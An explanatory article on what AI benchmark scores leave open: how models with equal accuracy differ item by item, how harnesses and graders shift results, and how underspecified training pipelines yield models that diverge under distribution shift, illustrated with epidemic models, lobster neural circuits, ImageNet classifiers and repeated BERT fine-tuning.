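# What benchmark scores leave open about a model's behaviour

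## What does a benchmark score record about a model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for grading the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run their models on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, publish the results as percentages, and decide which version to release partly from those results. Customers use the same percentages to choose a product or to judge whether a cheap model can replace an expensive one. Both groups treat these scores as evidence of what a model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. The strength of that evidence depends first on what goes into the scores.

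We can think of a language model as a rule that assigns every input a probability distribution over outputs. Given the question "Which animal is a mammal?" and four options, a model might put 80% of its probability on the dolphin, 15% on the shark and the rest elsewhere. Someone who asks the question a hundred times will see answers in roughly those proportions. The model's full behaviour is the collection of these distributions, one for each possible input, and there are too many inputs for anyone to write it down.

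An evaluator with a benchmark looks at n of those inputs. For each one the model produces an output, and a grader (an answer key, a suite of software tests, sometimes a second language model) turns the output into a number g, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The summary score is the average:

score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

When a grader marks each answer right or wrong, every item has a pass probability, which is the chance that the model answers it correctly on any given attempt. The score estimates the mean pass probability over the n items. A tested feature is an aspect of behaviour measured by a score that was used to choose or fit the model. Correctness on these n items can be a tested feature. Politeness, answer length and candour about mistakes are untested unless somebody grades them.

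### What the average leaves out

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't record which items a model got right. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers. But OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deduction with three objects.

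Even when each task is scored separately, two models with similar scores can do well on different items. Two variants of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, got 109 and 113 items right out of 250 in a task about humorous edits to names. One led by about 30 percentage points on items whose correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 points on items where it was C. Luo and colleagues selected these pairs as illustrations, so the gaps are not typical. They also estimated how much of every model's score came from doing well on items with particular correct options. When they removed that contribution for two models whose scores differed by just 14 items, one model rose hundreds of places in the ranking and the other fell hundreds.

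The average also doesn't show how a model's wrong answers were wrong. If the key has B, a model that picks A and a model that picks D both get zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on HELM, a widely used suite of benchmarks, when both models in a typical pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The other 40% or so of the time, they got the same grade for different errors. On open-ended questions, an even wider range of answers can get zero, including "I don't know" and a confident fabrication.

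A benchmark score doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. A model can score 70% on 100 items because it always gets the same 70 right, or because it has a 70% chance on each item. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller and colleagues developed statistical methods for separating the two patterns, and NIST's announcement of their work, *New Report*, gives an example. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, results for any one question were fairly consistent, and most of the variation was between questions. On the logic problems, a larger share of the variation came from inconsistent results on the same question. That difference matters to someone who needs the same answer each time they ask. Researchers at Princeton University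 made a broader case to NIST, calling accuracy "necessary but insufficient" after evaluating 14 frontier models over more than 500 runs with twelve measures of reliability, though they describe their findings as preliminary.

A benchmark score reflects only what the grader checks. A multiple-choice grader checks only the chosen letter, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as sound reasoning.

### How far two models with equal accuracy can differ

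Some of this loss has an exact size. Take two models with accuracies a and b on the same items, and let r be the share of items that both get right. The first model alone is right on a − r of the items and the second alone on b − r, so they differ in correctness on a + b − 2r. The overlap r cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. Nor can it fall below zero or below a + b − 1, because both sets of right answers have to fit into one list of items. Putting in the two extremes gives

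|a − b| ≤ share of items where correctness differs ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

Two models can both score 70% on the same 100 items and still fail different ones. If they fail the same 30 items, there are no items that only one of them gets right. If the first fails items 1 to 30 and the second fails items 31 to 60, there are 60 such items. If their failures are independent, the expected number is 42 (100 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

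Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived the equivalent limits on agreement to compare image classifiers with human observers. Accuracy constrains behaviour on the tested items more tightly as it rises. Two models at 95% can differ in correctness on at most 10% of the items, and two at 99% on at most 2%. These limits apply only to correctness, so two models that fail the same 30 multiple-choice items may still choose different wrong options on all 30.

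High accuracy makes raw agreement a poor measure of likeness, however. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two observers who answer independently at 95% accuracy will agree in correctness on 90.5% of items anyway. Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the two systems fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than chance predicts. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ, for two systems with equal accuracy, as the share of results that the second would have to copy from the first while answering independently the rest of the time. If two models each score 70% and have a κ of 0.5, one is right and the other wrong on 21% of items. The arithmetic does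 not determine where real pairs of models fall in the permitted range, but *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that language models with similar accuracy answer different subsets of questions correctly.

### From the tested items to other inputs

People mostly want to know how a model will do on inputs outside the benchmark, and for this they rely on held-out inputs, which played no part in fitting or choosing the model. In an ordinary held-out test, a developer sets aside a random portion of the data, trains the model on the remainder and scores it on the portion set aside. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. Its precision depends on the number of items. A model that gets 70% on 1,000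 randomly drawn inputs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), about 1.4 percentage points, so its accuracy on further inputs of that kind is probably within three points of 70%. This guarantee is useful, but it covers the model's average performance and not its performance on any particular input.

It also depends on the questions being drawn at random, but benchmark developers usually write or collect public benchmark questions by hand. NIST therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because a different set of questions might have produced a different result, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

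A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and the inputs it later receives. The held-out guarantee does not hold under such a shift. D'Amour and colleagues describe an image classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A test set from the same source contains the same kind of ink marks, so the classifier can score well on it, but that score does not estimate how well the classifier would do on photographs without ink.

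Researchers use stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to show behaviour that the ordinary score does not measure. They often also vary the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator and so fixes arbitrary details of training such as the model's initial parameters. D'Amour and colleagues used both methods and found that models with equal held-out scores could behave differently elsewhere. They call this condition of the training procedure underspecification.

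How a score was used also matters. Picking the best of ten finished models by score changes none of them. Fitting a model to a score means repeatedly adjusting its parameters in whatever direction raises the score, so the score helps shape the model's behaviour, possibly on inputs of every kind. After either use, the test items no longer provide fresh evidence. If ten models each have a true accuracy of 70% and their results on a 198-question test are independent, the best of them will score about 75% on average, but its expected accuracy on new questions of the same kind is still 70%. This overestimate is the only harm that selection does.

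### A score belongs to a model in a set-up

Describing a model as a rule from inputs to outputs leaves out the software around it. Somebody has to write the prompt, set the sampling randomness, and decide which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. Engineers call the program that handles these things a scaffold or a harness. Somebody also has to choose the grader. Luo and colleagues describe two ways of scoring the same multiple-choice prompt. The evaluator can compare the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each option, or to the letters A, B, C and D. Across four benchmarks, models' tendency to succeed on items that share a correct answer was stronger when the evaluator compared the letters.

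The set-up may matter little on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried different prompts and sampling settings for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for such a small test. The set-up can matter more on tasks with many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, changing only the scaffold shifted the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. Some hosts returned truncated replies or error messages, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers when it compared hosts.

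The most striking recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Its score reflects how many actions a player needs in comparison with humans, as well as whether the player finishes. In September 2026 the organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

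| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score on the same benchmark was 62.7% in the Standard runs and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter runs. Even with reasoning set to "none", the Provider Adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning after every action and began summarising old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect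 in the same direction.

Astra's two scores have different uses. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. A customer who will use those features has good reason to look at the Provider Adapter score. But it is a mistake to compare one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

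In Astra's case the model still chose every move. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined ComtradeBench, a benchmark where the scaffold completed nearly all of the task. ComtradeBench requires a model to fetch trade-style records from a deliberately faulty data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. In the original version, fixed code in the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and assembled the submission. Kimi and Claude, models from two unrelated companies, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

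Zhang and colleagues write the score as S(m, c, j), for a model m in a scaffold c with a grader j. A leaderboard holds c and j fixed, and its readers treat the result as a property of m. But if the scaffold makes every decision that matters and the grader checks only the form of the submission, every model that fills in the template properly gets the same score. Readers then can't learn anything about the model from the published scores. The grader in ComtradeBench also checked only form, and it gave 0.987 to both a correct set of records and an invented one.

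They then changed the scaffold and the grader separately, with seven models. Under the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical data, so even a grader that checked the records against the truth gave them all the same score. When the models made the decisions themselves but the old grader stayed, Llama-3.3-70B received 0.523 for records that were all wrong. The scores spread out properly, from 0 to 1, only when both the scaffold and the grader were changed.

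This is an extreme case, and Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it mainly on a single narrow benchmark. When they checked τ-bench, a better-known test of customer-service agents, its grader correctly rejected corrupted work. Switching among the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench still moved one model's average reward by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, although with 15 tasks per combination the differences were not statistically significant. Even when a benchmark is set up soundly, an average doesn't show how much a model's runs vary. On the repaired ComtradeBench, GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.930 and 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's worst scored 0.787.

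## Why can different models earn the same scores?

The equation x + y = 10 has two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Someone who knows only the sum can't tell whether the numbers are 5 and 5 or 12 and −2. D'Amour and colleagues use systems like this, with more unknowns than independent equations, to explain how models with equal scores can differ. Training a model means finding values for its parameters, and the data may not be enough to determine them.

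Suppose that a classifier checks a photograph for a bird's shape and for a natural background, and records each as 1 (present) or 0 (absent). It multiplies the shape value by a weight w₁ and the background value by a weight w₂, then adds the two. The output should be 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else. If every bird in the data is out in nature, and every other photograph shows neither cue, the classifier is perfect whenever

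w₁ + w₂ = 1

A bird classifier with weights (1, 0) on shape and background recognises birds by their shape, and one with weights (0, 1) recognises them by the background. Both score 100% on held-out photographs like those used in training. Given a bird on a city street, the first outputs 1 (bird) and the second outputs 0 (not bird). Real photographs have a milder form of this problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that birds tend to appear in nature and cars in cities, so either the object or the background is often enough to get the label right.

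*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that modern models often have so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well, and that training error cannot distinguish among them once it reaches zero. Different parameters can still produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same. The ambiguity matters only if the models give different outputs on an input that somebody cares about.

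### The equal-score set

D'Amour and colleagues define the problem in terms of a training pipeline, the whole procedure that takes in data and returns a finished model. They write F* for the equal-score set, the models that the pipeline could return with nearly the lowest expected error on data like the training data. A pipeline is underspecified when F* contains many models, and this causes trouble when those models behave differently on other kinds of input.

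Underspecification is therefore a property of the pipeline. The shape-based bird classifier works well on city streets, but the same pipeline could have produced the background-based one, and no score on the original photographs would have distinguished the two.

The size of the set depends on how much difference in score we ignore and on what the score covers. A developer who treats 90% and 91% as equal will have a larger set than one who doesn't. Adding photographs of birds in streets to the test would exclude the classifier that looks only at backgrounds. Teney and colleagues measure the size of the set with what they call the degree of underspecification. They take the largest group of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but give different predictions elsewhere, and calculate its share, by volume, of all the available models.

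Statisticians have a related idea, the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error falls below a threshold. The equal-score set is narrower because it contains only models that the pipeline could return, while the Rashomon set can include models that no training run would find.

### Structural and underspecified failures

A model that scores well and then fails on new inputs may have failed for one of two reasons. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the best-scoring model has to rely on a misleading cue. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that used doctors' ink marks. A doctor may have drawn a mark because of something the photograph does not show, so a classifier that ignores the ink has less information and cannot get the best score on the original data. In an underspecified failure, a sound model would have scored just as well, but the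 pipeline selects only by score and so does not favour the sound model.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. To fix a structural failure, a developer has to change the data or the objective and accept a lower score on the original test. To fix an underspecified failure, the developer can add a requirement, such as recognising birds in streets, possibly without lowering that score.

The two cases should also look different when a developer trains the model several times. If the best score requires the misleading cue, identically trained models should all show the same defect, whereas if the pipeline is underspecified, some may show it and others not. Differences between runs are therefore reliable evidence of underspecification, but a uniform failure doesn't rule it out. If background textures are easier to learn than shapes, for example, every run could settle on the background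 even though a shape-based model would score as well.

Teney and colleagues developed a way to search for models that score equally well but use different cues. They train several models of the same design together and penalise any two that respond to the same small changes in the input. A second penalty discourages the models from responding to changes that would not occur in natural images, such as changes to isolated pixels. In one test, the models answered questions about photographs, including whether a man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses. Three models gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the images.

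### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology in which the ambiguity is easy to calculate. The model divides a population of N people into those still susceptible (S), those infected (I) and those recovered (R):

dS/dt = −b(I/N)S

dI/dt = b(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here b is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

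dI/dt ≈ (b − 1/D) I

Infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this rate and almost nothing else, so they provide one condition for two unknowns. Two diseases with very different values of b and D can have the same growth rate:

| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate b, per day | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Infectious period D, in days | 10 | 2 |
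| Early growth rate b − 1/D, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R₀ = bD | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

In a city of a million people where 100 are infected at the start, each disease produces about 1,600 current infections after two weeks. But at their peaks, about 300,000 people are infected at once with one disease, and about 45,000 with the other.

R₀ explains the gap. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Infections stop rising when each case replaces itself exactly once, which happens when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R₀. With an R₀ of 3, two thirds of the population must have caught the disease by then, and with an R₀ of 1.4 only about 29%. To get the peak itself, write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that i + s −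 (ln s)/R₀ stays constant throughout the epidemic. It starts at about 1, and setting s to 1/R₀ gives

peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these equations, so the fitted model had the right form and only b and D were unknown. They estimated both by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. When they changed only the initial guess for D, the fits to the early data stayed the same but the forecasts varied widely. The peaks of the two forecasts they plot differ by orders of magnitude.

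A different kind of evidence would help much more than additional early case counts. If clinicians find that patients stay infectious for ten days, then D is 10, and the growth rate of 0.2 implies that b is 0.3. Epidemiologists whose models inform policy similarly use data on the course of infection in patients and on how often people meet.

### Equal networks with different weak points

In their next example, D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simple neural network with the formula

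f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

The matrix W turns an input x into N intermediate values. A fixed nonlinear function σ transforms each value, and the weights θ combine the results into one output. W is set at random before training, and training adjusts only θ. The correct answer is a linear function of the input, β₀ᵀx.

If the network has at least as many intermediate units as training examples, some choice of θ fits every example exactly, and usually many do. The pipeline selects the θ with the smallest overall size, which gradient descent also reaches when it starts from zero. The training data and W together determine this θ, so two networks trained on the same data differ only because the computer drew different random values for W.

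D'Amour and colleagues then let the network, the data set and the input dimension all grow in fixed proportion. In this limit nearly every W leads to the same average squared error on ordinary test inputs, which we can call E. But the networks make their errors in different places. If h₁ and h₂ are the errors of two networks on the same input, then

average of (h₁ − h₂)² = 2E − 2 × average of h₁h₂

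The left side is also the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, because the correct answer cancels out. It would be zero if the networks made the same errors. When there are many more units than examples, the theory predicts a value close to 2E over a wide range, so the average of h₁h₂ is close to zero and we can infer almost nothing about where one network errs from where the other does.

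This makes it possible to raise one network's error while barely affecting the others. D'Amour and colleagues add the same small vector x₀ to every test input. They choose x₀ at right angles to β₀, so that the correct answers don't change, and align it with the part of the target network's response that has nothing to do with the correct answer. The shift moves the target's outputs away from the truth and raises its error about threefold, with the increase proportional to the square of the alignment. In an independently drawn network, the irrelevant part of the response points in a largely unrelated direction, so the same shift barely raises the error. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs matched the calculation.

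D'Amour and colleagues had to know the target network's weights to find the shift. The result shows that every such network has a weak direction that ordinary test error does not reveal. It gives no estimate of how often real changes in the inputs lie along that direction.

### Matching the features of a lobster's rhythm

Scientists face a similar ambiguity when they fit a model to summary features of their measurements. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the lobster's pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that fire in a repeating three-part rhythm. They modelled it as three neurons that inhibit one another through seven connections, called synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 circuits that could be made from five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse.

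About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of each rhythm, including its period, the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the range found in the animals.

Those circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to one strong enough to control the receiving neuron's voltage. The seventh was almost always weak, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the matching circuits. Prinz and colleagues also picked three of the circuits as references and, for each, selected the circuits that came within 10% of it on all 15 features. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and within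 each group most synapses still varied over the full range.

The 15 features therefore tightly constrained one synapse but barely constrained most of the others. Circuits with different parameters might still behave alike in every situation a lobster encounters. Prinz and colleagues point out that the real circuit produces other rhythms when chemical signals alter its neurons. Requiring the simulated circuits to work properly under those changes would be a stress test in machine-learning terms, and it might eliminate more of them.

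Four years earlier, Roberts and Pashler's *How persuasive is a good fit?* had criticised psychologists for treating a close fit as strong support for a theory with adjustable parameters. It argued that readers also need to know how flexible the theory is, how firmly the data rule out what the theory cannot fit, and whether the theory could have fitted any plausible result. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* later said more simply that a fit means something only if the theory might plausibly have failed to fit. Kepler's account of the planets passes this test, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted it.

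The same reasoning applies to claims about how a model works. A score of 100% is no evidence that the bird classifier recognises shapes rather than backgrounds, because a classifier that looked only at backgrounds would also have scored 100%. Testing it on street photographs would provide evidence, because the two kinds of classifier would get different results on them.

### Does training reach the different models?

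In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is the right tool for finding out how nervous systems develop. A simulation can list every circuit that would work, but lobsters may grow only a few kinds. Some biological evidence supports Prinz and colleagues, since measurements of the same neuron in different animals show severalfold differences in its electrical properties. The objection is still a good one, and it applies more strongly to machine learning. Many models could earn the same score, but training may not reach very different ones, because the architecture, the data and the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) favour some solutions over others.

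The bird classifier shows how such a preference arises. Both cues have the same value in every training photograph, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), training always ends at (0.5, 0.5) and never at (1, 0) or (0, 1), although both of those would also score 100%. Starting from (0.6, 0), it ends at (0.8, 0.2), and starting from (0, 0.6), it ends at (0.2, 0.8). Each time, training ends at the perfect solution nearest to its starting point. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) proves a similar result for the weights of a simple type of neural network.

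Researchers call this kind of preference implicit regularisation, and have found many examples. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews several. For instance, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on common measures of error tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. The influence of the starting point can also fade during training. A common technique called weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. In the bird classifier, this gradually removes the difference between the two weights, so every run ends with nearly the same values.

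The objection is right that training can reach far fewer models than would fit the data. But the solution that training consistently favours need not be the sound one. If a programmer records a natural background as 2 instead of 1, the condition for a perfect score becomes w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Starting from zero, training now ends at (0.2, 0.4), and the output for a bird in the street drops from 0.5 to 0.2, while the score on the original photographs is still 100%. Training also favoured small weights in the random-feature networks, yet different draws of W still produced networks with different weak points.

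In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that developers pay too much attention to how fast an optimiser works and too little to which solutions it tends to reach. In one example, small networks learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimiser forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with two more common optimisers, even though the researchers used test error to decide when to stop training on each version. Shampoo also produced more compact internal representations from the same starting weights.

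Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day, combining four architectures with three optimisers and training each combination 13 times. Of the 66 possible pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in average test error. This does not prove that the errors were equal, but a stricter test found 31 pairs equivalent within a small margin that the researchers had set.

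They then trained networks with the same starting weights and the same batches of data, changing only the optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser made the forecasts differ 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating the run with the same optimiser did. The forecasts differed from each other by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of that error. Investors ranking shares by these forecasts would have traded noticeably more with some models than with others, for similar returns relative to risk.

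These results support part of the objection, since repeated runs with one optimiser stayed closer together. They also show that a developer can switch optimisers, see no change in the score and end up with a different model. The gaps may differ in size on other tasks. Share-price fluctuations are so hard to predict that a simple linear formula had lower error than any of the networks, and a noisy task allows many equally good answers. Cortesi and colleagues note that the choice of optimiser often affects test performance in vision and language.

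Measuring how far trained models diverge requires testing them on inputs unlike the training data. A researcher can run one pipeline many times, varying only choices that its developer considers arbitrary, such as the random seed. If the models have nearly equal ordinary scores and also agree on the unfamiliar inputs, training has constrained their behaviour in the respects tested. If they disagree, training has left that behaviour undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues, who ran retraining experiments of this kind, add that the disagreement should be large relative to the variation in ordinary scores and should reflect systematic differences between the models. It should also be hard to predict from the ordinary scores. If the models with slightly higher scores always did better on the unfamiliar inputs, the researcher should not have treated the scores as equal.

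Even if reruns agree, other equally good models could behave differently. Teney and colleagues needed their penalties because different starting weights did not always produce substantially different models. Their search can find models that ordinary training misses, and a developer who changes the optimiser or the data might reach one of them. If a few scores reliably predict the rest across models from many developers, training in practice probably produces only a small part of the range of possible models, at least in the abilities that those tests measure.

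## Do models trained to the same score behave alike on new kinds of input?

The most direct test is to run one training pipeline many times, changing only the seed or another arbitrary choice, confirm that the models' ordinary scores are nearly equal, and give every model the same stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues then check whether the spread in stress-test results is large, systematic and unpredictable from the ordinary scores.

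Researchers judge the size of the spread in stress-test scores against the spread in ordinary scores or the gap between models of different designs. They usually calculate a rank correlation to see whether the ordinary score predicts the stress-test score. It is 1 when the two scores put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The spread is systematic if, for instance, some copies of a model handle one kind of sentence differently from the others, but not if each copy missed a different handful of items by chance.

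The last check matters because a small test set adds its own spread to the scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to particular tasks by further training, called fine-tuning. Error rates for the smaller BERT had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the wider population of similar items, so most of the apparent difference between its runs came from which questions happened to be in the test set. For the larger BERT the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the spread reflected real differences between runs.

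### Fifty copies of an image classifier

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues ran an experiment on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of images. They stress-tested both models on ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

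| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on undamaged ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, two copies picked at random would differ by nearly three points on average. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, too many for the chance selection of images to explain a gap of that size. A copy's ordinary accuracy was no help in predicting its accuracy on damaged images, since every correlation between the two was statistically compatible with zero.

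But the effect depended heavily on the kind of damage. The copies' accuracies differed little when the brightness was changed, and they also differed little on ObjectNet. For BiT, ordinary accuracy predicted ObjectNet accuracy moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.47. D'Amour and colleagues still found some evidence of systematic differences on ObjectNet. They calculated how much the copies' accuracies would vary if errors fell on them at random. The real variation was larger than nearly all of the random results on ObjectNet, but not on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

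Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on many individual inputs. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and on 51% of ObjectNet photographs, although their ObjectNet scores were almost the same. Much of this increase comes from the difficulty of ObjectNet, because models that make more mistakes have more opportunities to make different ones. The copies got 24% of ImageNet and 74% of ObjectNet wrong, so on both tests they disagreed about two thirds as often as they erred.

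### Clinics and populations

The same group tested a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies with different seeds and tried them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera's set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not fully explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). The group also compared two of the copies on calibration, which is how well a model's stated risks match the real frequency of disease. The two were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

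The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Its ten copies varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, which could mean that how fairly the model treats different patients depends on an arbitrary seed. But D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, and sampling noise could explain the variation in three of the four skin types they tested. The other, with 798 images, showed some sign of variation beyond sampling noise (p = 0.03), but one such result in four tests is weak evidence.

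D'Amour and colleagues also tested a polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye. Many variants nearly always occur together, so analysts group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. The choice of representative hardly affects accuracy in the population used to fit the score. The researchers built 1,000 versions of the score, varying the representatives rather than the random seed. They fitted these to British participants in the UK Biobank and tested them on participants whom the study classed as non-British. Accuracy varied far more among the non-British participants, and a version's accuracy among British participants barely predicted its accuracy among the others, with a rank correlation of 0.135. The standard method of choosing representatives was slightly more accurate than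 random choice for British participants, but no more accurate for the others.

### One hundred versions of BERT

The experiment with the widest spread used a language model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a benchmark where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

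All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. They also gave similar answers on individual items, with any two models agreeing on 93.1% of the labels on average. Of the 9,815 items, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a stress test for shortcuts that a model could learn from MNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. It works for many ordinary pairs, but it leads a model to conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On items with the subject and object swapped, the 100 models scored from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On similar items with prepositional phrases, they scored from 4% to 76%.

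The models varied this much in only one of the six main HANS categories, and their results in the other five were reasonably consistent. Even in the variable category, all the models failed on passive sentences, scoring between 0% and 4%. The seed therefore made a large difference on some constructions and almost none on others. No model mastered the swapped sentences either, since even the best score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

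The differences between the models appear to be systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that did relatively well on these items and the ones that followed the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. This landscape is the surface that gives the training error for every possible setting of the parameters. McCoy and colleagues had similarly suggested that training could settle in any of many equally attractive low points.

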